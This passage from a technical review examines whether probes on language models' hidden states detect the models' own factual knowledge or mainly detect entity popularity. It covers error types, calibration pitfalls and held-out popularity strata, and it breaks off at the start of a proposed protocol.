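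Ferrando and colleagues separately searched an older 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model for features that predict errors, using the model's state just before the answer. The best feature ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active on statements about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. It was a much noisier signal than the recognition features, which were active almost exclusively on one kind of name.

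### Familiar athletes and invented achievements

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn’t Know?* (2026) compared recognition and accuracy on the same people. It tested four versions of Bielik, a Polish language model, on 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure but real ones and 42 with invented names. The prompt, in Polish, was "Who is [name]? Answer in one sentence." The study also tested recognition on cities, writers and musicians, with similar results.

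One of its measures needs no trained probe. Let aᵢ be the activation of neuron i in one layer at the last token of the prompt. Each neuron's share of the activity is

pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σ aⱼ²

and the concentration of activity is Σ pᵢ². If one neuron accounts for all the activity, the concentration is 1. If 1,000 neurons share it equally, the concentration is 0.001. A second measure is the entropy of the same shares, which is higher when the activity is more spread out. The table gives the better of the two measures for each model, along with the number of famous athletes about whom all five sampled answers were right.

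| Model | AUROC, famous or invented name | All five answers right, strict grading | All five answers right, lenient grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.946 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 0.984 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 0.957 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 0.972 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smallest model's activations distinguished famous names from invented ones nearly as well as the largest model's did, but the smallest model rarely described the famous athletes without error. It often identified the person correctly and then added an invented achievement. Strict grading exaggerates these errors because it also rejects answers that the length limit cut short, but both columns rise steadily with model size.

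A trained probe separated famous from invented names even better, with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. The oddness of the invented names does not explain these results, because the untrained measures also separated famous athletes from obscure real ones, with an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00. Their AUROC for separating obscure athletes from invented ones was only 0.70 to 0.82.

Ranking the answers about famous athletes by correctness was much harder. On the comparisons with enough right and wrong answers, the trained probe's AUROC ranged from 0.58 for the smallest model to 0.93 for the largest. The paper treats even the 0.93 as only suggestive because there were just 42 athletes. For the largest model on the same comparison, the untrained measures reached 0.68, close to the 0.70 from uncertainty over the first token of the answer.

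The paper also reports that agreement among five sampled answers predicted correctness with an AUROC of up to 0.87, and concludes that agreement succeeds where the activation measures fail. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the agreement figure covers all 126 athletes, including obscure and invented ones about whom a right answer is unlikely or impossible, while the activation measures were tested only on ranking answers about the famous athletes.

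Although the activations distinguished the names so well, the models almost never declined to answer. Their 2,520 answers about athletes included two refusals, both from the largest model, and one hedged reply. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals, but Gemma 4 12B, given the same prompts, refused all five times it was asked about 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones. A familiarity signal that probes can read therefore doesn't ensure that a model will abstain. Training probably explains much of the difference between the models.

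### Errors that use an association and errors that do not

Cheang and colleagues tried to separate recall from truth by sorting wrong answers by how much the model had relied on the name in the question. In the usual account of factual recall, the early layers build information about the subject at the tokens of its name. Attention in the middle layers then carries this information to the last token of the prompt, and the upper layers extract the answer. Blocking attention to the name interrupts the transfer to the last token.

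The procedure was as follows:

1. Take facts about people from Wikidata and turn them into unfinished sentences, such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". The four relations are father, mother, spouse and date of birth.
2. Have Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete each sentence, and grade the answers by matching names and, where that fails, with another language model.
3. For each wrong answer, block attention to the subject's name and measure how much the model's output probabilities change.
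4. Compare this change with the average change for correct answers. If it is larger, the error is associated. Otherwise it is unassociated.

They measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the original distribution over possible outputs, Q the distribution after blocking and M the average of the two,

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

With logarithms to base 2, the divergence lies between 0 (no change) and 1 (no overlap). Suppose the model chooses between two cities on each question. If blocking reduces the probability of Chicago from 0.80 to 0.10 on one question, the divergence is about 0.40. If it reduces the probability of Portland from 0.30 to 0.20 on another, the divergence is about 0.01, so the name had little effect on the answer.

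| Answers | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 (29%) | 3,354 (27%) |
| Associated errors | 1,406 (11%) | 1,284 (10%) |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 (60%) | 7,655 (62%) |

The counts depend on the threshold, which is the average reliance on the name among correct answers. Some correct answers fall below this average, so an error can rely on the name as much as they do and still count as unassociated. A lower threshold would move some errors into the associated group. The method also treats every correct answer as recalled, including any lucky guesses.

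The groups differ in attention by definition, so the researchers compared other parts of the computation. Corrupting the hidden states of the subject or the last token strongly affected correct answers and associated errors but had much less effect on unassociated errors. In Llama's middle layers, the subject's hidden states were about 5% shorter for unassociated errors than for correct answers, while those for associated errors were about the same length as for correct answers.

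The states at the last token differed more. By layer 25, their average cosine similarity to one another (1 for vectors pointing the same way) was about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, but 0.5 among unassociated errors. When the model had little information about a person, its state varied less from person to person, probably because it mostly reflected the prompt's wording.

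Cheang and colleagues then trained probes to separate correct answers from one kind of error at a time. Each training set had 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers, and each test set had 200 of each. The figures below are AUROCs for Llama, averaged over five random splits.

| Predictor | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
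| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Answer probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Subject popularity (page views) | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Every method did well on unassociated errors and much worse on associated ones. Answer probability and subject popularity were no better than chance on associated errors. Agreement among five sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.84 on unassociated errors and 0.62 on associated ones. The last-token probe reached 0.69 on associated errors, so the hidden states carry some information that separates recalled truths from recalled errors, although part of that score may come from the type of question.

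The researchers also fine-tuned Llama to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors while keeping its correct answers. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, no more than the 29.5% it refused of those it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it to refuse questions that had led to associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

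### Better ranking with worse probabilities

The mix of errors depends heavily on popularity. Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three bands by page views. These are Llama's results for the lowest and highest bands.

| Popularity band | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Associated errors are about 1% of all errors in the lowest band (1 of 95) and 29% in the highest (14 of 48). These errors are the hardest for probes, so ranking could be easier for rare entities.

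If one scoring rule is applied to both kinds of error, and a share r of the errors are associated, then

AUROC = r × AUROC on associated errors + (1 − r) × AUROC on unassociated errors

With the last-token figures, this gives

- rare entities: 0.01 × 0.69 + 0.99 × 0.93 ≈ 0.93
- popular entities: 0.29 × 0.69 + 0.71 × 0.93 ≈ 0.86

This is an illustration rather than a measurement, partly because the two AUROCs come from separately trained probes, which departs from the formula's conditions. When Cheang and colleagues included both kinds of error in the training data, the AUROC on unassociated errors fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

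Second, the correct answers came from all popularity levels. Most were about better-known people, while unassociated errors were more common for obscure ones, so a probe could raise its AUROC a lot by detecting fame. Page views alone gave an AUROC of 0.87. Everyone in the lowest popularity band is obscure, so much of that advantage would disappear there, and the true AUROC could be well below 0.93.

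Lucky guesses have the opposite effect, and in the earlier example they made ranking worse on rare entities. Cheang and colleagues chose relations whose answers are hard to guess, so their data probably contain few lucky guesses. Ranking may therefore get better or worse on rare entities depending on the relation. For nationality or language, guesses could matter more than the shortage of associated errors.

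Even if ranking improves, the probe's probabilities can be much too high. A probe trained on equal numbers of right and wrong answers has a base accuracy of 50% built into its output, but accuracy in the lowest band is 5%. If nothing else changed, the earlier odds correction would reduce a probability of 0.80 to 0.17.

The same thing happens with a fixed cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.5, the last-token detector for unassociated errors caught 86.7% of those errors and accepted 92.5% of correct answers. Suppose that these rates hold in both bands and that the detector accepts associated errors as often as correct answers, because their hidden states overlap so much. For 2,000 questions in each band, the results would be:

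| | Highest band | Lowest band |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 962 of 1,040 | 93 of 100 |
| Associated errors accepted | 259 of 280 | 19 of 20 |
| Unassociated errors accepted | 90 of 680 | 250 of 1,880 |
| Correct share of accepted answers | 73% | 26% |

In the highest band, most of the accepted errors are associated errors, which the detector cannot recognise. Nearly all of those in the lowest band are unassociated errors. The detector usually catches this kind, but they are so common that the 13% it misses outnumber the correct answers. AUROC can therefore be higher on rare entities even when the accepted answers are far less reliable.

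### Half-familiar names

The sharp separation between known and unknown names comes partly from how researchers choose the names. Ferrando and colleagues discarded entities if the model got exactly one fact about them right, and the Bielik study compared famous athletes with very obscure ones. Many real questions are about people and things in between.

The closest evidence on names that a model has only partly learned comes from the Gemma 4 models in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn’t Know?* The famous athletes and musicians on its list are known mainly in Poland, and Gemma 4 knew little about them. Under strict grading, the smaller model described 3 of the 42 famous athletes correctly and the larger one 7. The AUROC for telling famous names from invented ones was 0.66 to 0.87 for athletes and musicians, and 0.92 to 1.00 for cities and writers. The familiarity signal therefore seems to depend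 on what the particular model has learned, and it is weaker for partly learned names.

A probe trained only on well-known and unknown entities may give a half-familiar name a score of about 0.5. That score would indicate that the model's internal state is about halfway between the two groups. It would not mean that the model answers half of the questions about that entity correctly, because the probe's training data included no half-familiar entities.

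Half-familiar names can also lead to confident errors. The Bielik study cites Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who traced made-up answers to "known answer" features that activated when they should not have. If part of a name is familiar, the model may recognise the name without having the fact it needs, or recall a fact about something else.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) give an example of the second problem. They asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. When they asked it to judge proposed answers, it gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" each a 0.98 probability of being true.

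This looks like an associated error about an obscure subject, although nobody tested that by blocking attention to the name. Cheang and colleagues asked only about people, to avoid ambiguous subjects such as songs with the same title. Their 1% figure may therefore be too low for rare products, songs and places, whose names often contain a better-known name.

### Facts that are stored but not produced

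The Volvo question also shows that a model can carry information about the right answer and still not give it. Gekhman and colleagues measured a model's knowledge of a fact by scoring a set of right and wrong answers to the same question:

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

For the Volvo question, there were two acceptable answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs. Answer probability ranked three pairs correctly, so K was 0.375. A probe on the hidden state after each proposed answer ranked all eight correctly, so K was 1. Yet the model never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples. Despite the perfect ranking, the probe gave the acceptable answers low probabilities, 0.465 for "Volvo Buses" and 0.08 for "Volvo".

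The main experiment used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best measure based on output probabilities. Those measures included the probability of "True" when the model judged an answer. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B.

In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% when not counting questions where the model had produced another acceptable wording or gave the listed answer a probability of 0.01 or more. The researchers had to add the right answer themselves, which may have made it easier to pick out. Some of the competing answers could have been invented names, and a preference for real names would then favour the right one.

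These findings seem to conflict with Cheang and colleagues' conclusion that hidden states mainly reflect recall rather than truth, but the two studies use different probes. Cheang and colleagues probe the last-token state before the answer and compare different questions, while Gekhman and colleagues probe the state after a proposed answer, which gives the model something to check, and compare answers to the same question. This fits the result from *HARISSA*, where a probe did much better after the answer than before it.

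A knowledge predictor should label the Volvo question "wrong", even if the fact is stored. A probe that detected stored facts perfectly would be overconfident on such questions. Stored facts are also difficult to extract. When Gekhman and colleagues used their probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers, average accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It rose to 32.0% when they added the right answer whenever it was missing, but a real system would not have that answer to add.

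Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for the right answer inside the model before it responded. They tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 500 PopQA questions. One method applies the model's final output step to its middle layers to see which tokens score highest there. The right answer counted as readable if its first token scored higher in those layers than up to eight answers to other questions with the same relation.

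When a model favoured a wrong first token, the right one was still readable with one method in 23% to 42% of cases, depending on the model. A trained probe gave 27% to 31%, compared with 10% to 15% for the same probe trained on random labels, so the signal is real. But these two methods and a third all agreed on only 10% to 16% of the errors. Ruscio and Thompson therefore describe these answers as readable by a particular method and do not claim that the model believes them.

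Even when a probe could read the right answer from the model's internal state, the model was not necessarily close to producing it. The researchers tested this with an edit that requires knowing the right answer. They changed the model's final state to raise support for the answer's first token to the level typical of the model's successful answers. The edit made that token the model's top choice in 83% to 92% of the errors, but answers the probe could read were no easier to recover than those it could not. The full answer was right in only 31% to 38% of the edited cases, because a wrong name can start with the same token as the right one.

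Rare answers may be at a disadvantage at this stage. In 67% to 82% of the errors, the model's average final state already favoured the wrong token over the right one, and this preference was stronger for common tokens. But removing the direction associated with token frequency recovered the right first token in at most 5.4% of errors, so frequency alone does not explain them. Neither study of unproduced answers reported results by popularity, so we don't know whether such answers are more common for rare entities.

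Whether a model produces a fact also depends on the prompt. For 18 to 45 questions per model, Ruscio and Thompson found one prompt format that produced the right answer and another that did not. They copied the hidden state at the last token from the successful prompt into the unsuccessful one, about three-quarters of the way through the network. The model then produced the right first token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when they copied the state from a different question. The same fact can therefore be labeled "right" with one format and "wrong" with another, and a predictor trained on the first format may be overconfident on the second.

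## Whether a predictor detects knowledge or only popularity

A knowledge predictor can score well on a mixture of popular and rare questions even if it cannot distinguish, within either group, the questions the model will get right from those it will get wrong. Suppose the model correctly answers 70% of 1,000 popular questions and 10% of 1,000 rare ones, and the predictor outputs 0.70 for every popular question and 0.10 for every rare one.

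| | Known questions | Unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| Popular | 700 | 300 |
| Rare | 100 | 900 |
| Total | 800 | 1,200 |

The AUROC compares a random known question with a random unknown one. The known question is popular with probability 700/800 = 0.875, and the unknown one is rare with probability 900/1,200 = 0.75. The comparison can turn out in three ways:

- The known question is popular and the unknown one is rare, so the known one scores higher. The probability is 0.875 × 0.75 ≈ 0.656.
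- Both come from the same stratum, so they tie. The probability is 0.875 × 0.25 + 0.125 × 0.75 ≈ 0.313.
- The known question is rare and the unknown one is popular, so the known one scores lower. The probability is 0.125 × 0.25 ≈ 0.031.

A tie counts as half, so the pooled AUROC is 0.656 + 0.313/2 ≈ 0.81. Within each stratum, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.50. Calibration would not reveal the problem either, because the predicted probabilities match the model's accuracy in both strata.

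The pooled score also gives little credit for ranking questions well within a stratum. Suppose a second predictor scores every popular question above every rare one, but also ranks the questions within each stratum with an AUROC of 0.75. Its pooled AUROC is 0.656 + 0.313 × 0.75 ≈ 0.89. This is only 0.08 higher than the first predictor's, even though the second is far more useful for choosing which rare questions to answer.

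### Subtracting what the question reveals

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, argue that probes owe much of their success to the question, not to anything they detect about the model. Their argument has four premises:

1. The hidden state that a probe reads mixes information about the question, such as its topic and form, with information about the model, such as whether it has the fact. Only a prediction from information about the model counts as self-knowledge.
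2. A small, separate text encoder captures the information about the question.
3. The encoder knows few facts, and what it knows is independent of what the large model knows.
4. The contributions of the two kinds of information to the AUROC roughly add up.

It follows that the probe's AUROC minus the encoder's AUROC estimates the contribution of self-knowledge.

Seo and colleagues used Sentence-BERT, an encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, to turn questions into vectors. They trained a classifier on these vectors to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. Although the classifier received no information from inside Llama, it reached an AUROC of 0.83 on ParaRel, a set of factual questions in 31 domains, and 0.67 to 0.70 on five other datasets.

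ParaRel is easy for such a classifier because Llama gets nearly everything right in some domains and nearly everything wrong in others. Some of those errors come from the dataset, which accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field of work, although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. If many questions about fields of work have this fault, a predictor can learn to expect a "wrong" label for all of them.

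The researchers then trained on 15 of the domains and tested on the other 16. The differences below come from the unrounded scores.

| Llama 3 8B on ParaRel | Encoder | Probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same domains | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| Held-out domains | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |

The probe's score fell from 0.89 to 0.70 when the kind of question changed. It lost much of its advantage over chance, so it had relied heavily on the domain. But the data were split by domain rather than popularity, and famous and obscure entities can appear on both sides of the split. The fall therefore doesn't show what happens when the entities become rarer.

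A simpler signal transferred better than the probe. Seo and colleagues told Llama to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of its leading candidates for the first token. This average had an AUROC of 0.69 on the original domains, far below the probe's, but 0.73 on the held-out domains, slightly above the probe's. They suggest that a single number can encode little about a question's topic, so the average depends more on the model.

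### Whether AUROCs can be subtracted

The probe's lead over the encoder is larger on the held-out domains, but the encoder's lower score there also leaves more room for improvement. On the original domains, the probe could gain at most 0.174 and gained 35% of that. On the held-out domains, it could gain at most 0.425 and gained 30%. Seo and colleagues conclude from the larger lead that the probe makes more use of information about the model once the shortcuts are gone, but as a share of the possible gain, the lead did not grow.

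The difference did not grow in absolute terms on every dataset either. On Explain, a dataset where the model has to explain an entity, holding out domains reduced the difference from 0.153 to 0.067.

Subtraction also credits the question with any information the encoder and the hidden state share. Seo and colleagues present their method as a special case of Shapley analysis, which divides a joint result among the factors that produced it. A full Shapley value averages a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Suppose question information alone gives an AUROC of 0.75, model information alone gives 0.80, and both together give 0.85. Model information adds 0.10 when added second and 0.30 over chance when added first, so its Shapley value is 0.20, twice what subtraction gives. In practice, nobody can calculate this value, because the hidden state doesn't separate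 the two kinds of information.

A more direct test adds hidden states to the best available baseline and measures the improvement. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) did this in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, with a baseline that included the question, the answer, token probabilities and agreement among samples. This baseline is much stronger than a question-only one because it includes signals from the model's output. They used two cybersecurity tasks. In one, the model produced catalogue identifiers for attack techniques and software weaknesses, and the errors were invented identifiers. The other was a multiple-choice test.

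For invented identifiers, adding hidden states raised the AUROC by only 0.002 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.004 for Llama 3.1 8B. On the multiple-choice test, the gains were 0.029 and 0.060, though Llama's fell to 0.039 when the baseline also included the model's full response. Hidden states on their own detected invented identifiers better than wrong choices, but they improved on the baseline less for identifiers. For Qwen, the identifier alone already gave an AUROC of 0.98, which left almost no room for improvement. A probe's score on its own is therefore a poor guide to how much it adds to a baseline.

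The conclusion also depends on how good the baseline is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports on 412 responses in which the model had not yet stated an answer after 48 tokens. A probe on the hidden states predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.52 for simple features of the visible text and 0.64 for a classifier based on word frequencies. A fine-tuned language model predicted better from the text than these two baselines, and across questions the hidden states did not beat every text-based predictor. Only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong, so these figures are imprecise.

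### Whether a small encoder recognises famous names

Seo and colleagues discuss shortcuts such as domain, question type, incomplete answer lists and questions whose answers change over time. They do not include popularity among these shortcuts, and it does not clearly belong to either side of their division.

Sentence-BERT also learned from text, where famous names are more common than obscure ones, so its vector for "Albert Einstein" may carry some information about fame. A classifier trained on Llama's right and wrong answers could use that information. Subtracting Sentence-BERT's score from the probe's would then remove part of the effect of popularity. But such a small model probably can't recognise many moderately famous people whom Llama does recognise. The effect of their fame would remain in the difference and look like self-knowledge, so the difference is a poor measure of how much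 a probe depends on popularity.

A second large language model is a better control, because it has probably seen most of the same famous names. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict one model's correctness from its own hidden states or from those of another model reading the same question. The figures below, for TriviaQA, are the AUROC of the model's own probe minus that of the best probe on another language model, averaged over layers.

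| Model being predicted | All questions | Questions on which the models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.018 | +0.034 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | +0.018 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.010 | +0.015 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.010 | +0.022 |

On the full set, only Gemma had an advantage in predicting its own success. Ashuach and colleagues point out that the models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so anything that shows whether one model knows the answer usually predicts the other's success too. To remove this effect, they tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Each model's own states then had a small but statistically significant advantage on TriviaQA and none on mathematics problems.

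Popularity cannot explain this advantage if both models recognise the same names, so the advantage is some of the best evidence that hidden states contain information about what a particular model knows. But it exaggerates how useful that information is in practice. If the other model's states show that it knows the answer, a probe trained on the full set will usually predict success for both models. That prediction is always wrong on the disagreement questions, where the model being predicted fails whenever the other succeeds.

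The absolute scores on these questions are also low. The paper also reports each difference as a share of the room for improvement, so the scores can be calculated. For the three smaller models, the model's own probe had an average AUROC of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the TriviaQA disagreements. Kadavath and colleagues found a similarly small difference when they compared two models on questions that only one of them got right.

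*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) compared two larger models, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B, by fine-tuning each to predict its own success and the other's on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. When they saw only the questions, the two models predicted Qwen's success about equally well, and Llama's too. This agrees with the full-set results from Ashuach and colleagues, but the researchers did not separate out the questions on which the models disagreed, so a small advantage in predicting a model's own success could have gone unnoticed.

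### Whether popularity is legitimate evidence

Some object that a predictor's success is not evidence of introspection if it relies on popularity, because an entity's popularity is the same for every model. A predictor based on page views would give the same score for GPT-3 and for a model trained on no text about the entity. It may predict success, but it doesn't detect anything about the model. Seo and colleagues make the same objection to predictions based on a question's domain. They imagine a model that knows little history but knows about Abraham Lincoln. A predictor that has learned only that the model is bad at history will wrongly predict failure on questions about Lincoln.

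The case for using popularity to predict whether an answer will be right is that popularity helps to cause knowledge. Robertson and colleagues use it to estimate a question's difficulty because well-known entities are more likely to appear in the training data, which makes accurate recall more likely. *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (2025) applies this idea to retrieval, with classifiers that use page views, the number of facts a database holds about each entity, and the type of question to decide when a system needs to look something up. These classifiers can decide without running the language model.

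These positions conflict less than they seem to, because one is about what a predictor detects and the other is about whether its predictions are useful. Popularity affects correctness mostly through what a model has learned. If a probe measured that learning perfectly, adding popularity would barely improve its predictions. Real signals are imperfect, and Ni and colleagues, as described earlier, improved predictions based on confidence by adding counts from Wikipedia. A developer can reasonably use both confidence and popularity, but should not describe the contribution from popularity as the model's knowledge of itself.

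Whether popularity is good enough depends on the use:

| Use | Is popularity enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding when to retrieve documents for a broad mix of questions | Often | Accuracy differs greatly between famous and obscure entities |
| Choosing which questions about obscure entities to answer | No | All the entities have similar popularity |
| Predicting success on tail relations of famous people | No | Popularity is high whether or not the model knows the fact |
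| Checking what a model has learned from further training | No | Training the model does not change page views |
| Showing that a model can detect its own knowledge | No | Popularity is the same for every model |

Even when used for retrieval, a popularity threshold must be set with labelled answers from the particular model. Larger models in the PopQA experiments improved mainly on questions about popular subjects, and Giordano and Razniewski concluded that the effect of popularity depends on the model. Two models can therefore have very different chances of answering correctly about subjects with the same number of page views.

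The objection matters most when a predictor moves from popular to rare entities. In the opening example, popularity accounted for the whole pooled AUROC of 0.81 but did not help within the rare stratum. So even someone who cares only about useful predictions has to find out whether the predictor detects anything besides popularity.

### KEEN and page views

*Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* introduced KEEN, a probe that was an early attempt to improve on popularity as a predictor of what a model knows. Gottesman and Geva gave each model the prompt "This document describes" followed by an entity's name. They averaged the hidden states at the name's last token across three neighbouring layers, about three-quarters of the way through the network. A single layer of weights turned this average into a score between 0 and 1. They trained the probe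 to predict the share of questions about the entity that the model answered correctly.

The KEEN study used 3,472 entities from PopQA, with about five questions for each, and tested the probe on entities outside the training set. The models were GPT-2 XL, two sizes of Pythia, two sizes of Llama 2, and Vicuna 13B, all now several generations old. Depending on the model, the KEEN score had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with accuracy, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for page views.

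But raw page views are a weak baseline. A few entities have extremely high view counts, which distort an ordinary correlation, and the PopQA results suggest that accuracy rises with the logarithm of popularity. In a second task, Gottesman and Geva predicted what share of the claims in a model's biography of a person would be accurate. For Vicuna, raw page views had a correlation of 0.37, while the logarithm of popularity with a threshold had 0.65, almost equal to KEEN's 0.66. They report that KEEN still did better in every other case, but the comparison with raw views exaggerates its advantage.

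An experiment that changed a model's knowledge provides better evidence that KEEN responds to more than popularity. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B separately on Wikipedia paragraphs about each of 20 entities. Accuracy on questions about the target entity rose by an average of 0.16, and the entity's KEEN score rose by 0.18, although its page views did not change. But the paragraphs also gave the model more exposure to the entity's name, so a probe that detects the model's familiarity with a name, rather than its knowledge of the entity, might have shown the same rise.

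In the same experiment, fine-tuning made the models worse at questions about other entities, but the KEEN scores for those entities hardly changed. For 85 of them, average accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24 while the average score rose from 0.46 to 0.49. When the researchers copied the entity's hidden states from a middle layer to a point near the end of the network, skipping most of the fine-tuned layers in between, accuracy returned almost to its original level. The model still had the information but had stopped using it to answer. A predictor of stored knowledge can therefore overestimate a model's accuracy after an update.

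KEEN also tended to score too high for entities the models knew little about and too low for those they knew well. Any imperfect predictor would produce this pattern, so it doesn't show that KEEN is overconfident on rare entities. If each prediction equals the average accuracy of the entities with that score, a line fitted to predictions against actual accuracy has a slope of r², where r is the correlation between them. For Pythia 12B, r was 0.64, which gives a slope of about 0.41, and mean accuracy was about 0.35. Even a perfectly calibrated probe would therefore give entities on which the model got every question wrong an average score of 0.35 − 0.41 × 0.35 ≈ 0.21.

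The pattern arises because the comparison groups entities by how well the model did, which nobody can know in advance. Grouping them by popularity would avoid this and show whether KEEN is overconfident on rare entities. KEEN also scores each entity rather than each question, so it can't distinguish a common relation from a rare one for the same person.

### Hidden states and question text in small models

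A more recent paper, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026), compared hidden states with several question-only baselines, including on questions labelled obscure. Kazei used Google's Gemini model to generate 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema, covering well-known facts, obscure facts, and events after the models' training data ended. One baseline used word frequencies. The others used simple features such as length and capital letters, with or without the question's domain and difficulty category.

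The table below shows how often each method correctly predicted whether Qwen3 1.7B's answer would be right. The first column of percentages comes from always predicting the more common outcome.

| Questions | Constant prediction | Best question-only baseline | Probe | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (784) | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 points |
| Well-known and obscure (296) | 52.7% | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 points |
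| Obscure only (153) | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 points |

The probe does much better than a constant prediction, especially on the 296 questions about events before the cutoff, but it adds at most three points over the question-only baselines and nothing on the obscure questions. Even these small gains may be slightly overstated, because Kazei used the best of 29 layers for the probe. With only 153 obscure questions, a difference of 2.5 points is about four questions, so the result doesn't rule out a modest benefit or show that using hidden states makes predictions worse.

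The "obscure" label here is also based on judged difficulty rather than measured popularity. The obscure questions include who was the 27th president of the United States (William Howard Taft) and who was chancellor of West Germany from 1969 to 1974 (Willy Brandt). Both men are famous, but a very small model gets these questions wrong. Predictors can use other shortcuts within the category, such as a question's domain. Among questions about events before the cutoff, the model answered 77% correctly in history but 27% in cinema. This difference may help explain how a question-only baseline could reach 83% on obscure questions. Restricting a test to questions of similar popularity would not remove such differences between domains.

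The result does not hold for every small model. On samples from PopQA with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B beat the best question-only baseline by 24.9 points, compared with 4.4 for Qwen3 1.7B. On TriviaQA, the gains were 21.3 points for Llama and 9.6 for Qwen. Size does not seem to be the main reason, since the larger Qwen3 4B gained only 5.8 points on PopQA. Without refusals, Llama's gains were still 20.8 points on PopQA and 17.7 on TriviaQA, so refusals explain only a small part of its advantage.

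Llama's probe also transferred better. When Kazei fitted it on one dataset and tested it on another without refitting, it kept 81% of its average margin over a constant prediction. The probes for Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 2 2B did worse on average than a constant prediction. Kazei suggests that Llama's post-training may be responsible, because it teaches the model to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently but wrongly. The experiment can't confirm this because the models differ in many other ways.

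Llama's large gains also don't show that its probe detects more than popularity. PopQA mixes famous and obscure subjects, and none of Kazei's baselines included page views. A classifier based on word frequencies has no information about whether a name absent from its training questions is famous, but Llama's hidden states probably contain that information. A probe that detected only whether a name was famous could therefore beat these baselines on PopQA. Llama's probe gained 12.3 points on the obscure questions in the 784-question test, but resampling the individual questions showed that this gain was consistent with zero.

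## Testing and recalibrating on held-out popularity strata

Most of the experiments described so far mixed famous and obscure entities in their training data, test data or both. Measuring what happens when a predictor moves from popular facts to rare ones requires keeping popularity strata apart. A popularity stratum is a group of questions whose entities fall in one band of a popularity measure. A held-out stratum is one not used to train the predictor, calibrate it or choose its threshold.

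### How pooling hides miscalibration

Suppose a test set has equal numbers of popular and rare questions, the model answers 70% of the popular ones and 10% of the rare ones correctly, and the predictor outputs 0.40 for every question.

| Questions | Accuracy | Mean prediction | Signed calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.30 |
| Rare | 0.10 | 0.40 | +0.30 |
| All | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

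The pooled gap is zero because underconfidence on popular questions cancels overconfidence on rare ones. The pooled ECE is also zero, since every prediction falls in the same bin. Both values depend on the mix of questions. If 90% were rare, the model's accuracy would be 16% and the same predictor would be overconfident by 24 percentage points.

Predictors with more varied outputs can have the same problem. In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model asked about US state capitals and about citations for theorems in functional analysis. A confidence score can be perfectly calibrated over all the questions while being too low for the capitals and too high for the citations.

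Sampling equally from strata of different sizes, as Giordano and Razniewski did with their three popularity bands, also changes the pooled result. DeepSeek V3.2's precision averages 0.43 if the bands count equally, but 0.40 if they are weighted by size. Neither average shows the precision within any one band, so a test of rare facts should report each stratum separately.

### A protocol for held-out strata

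1. Choose the popularity measure and the cut-offs between strata before looking at any results.
2. Divide entities, not questions, between the training and test sets.
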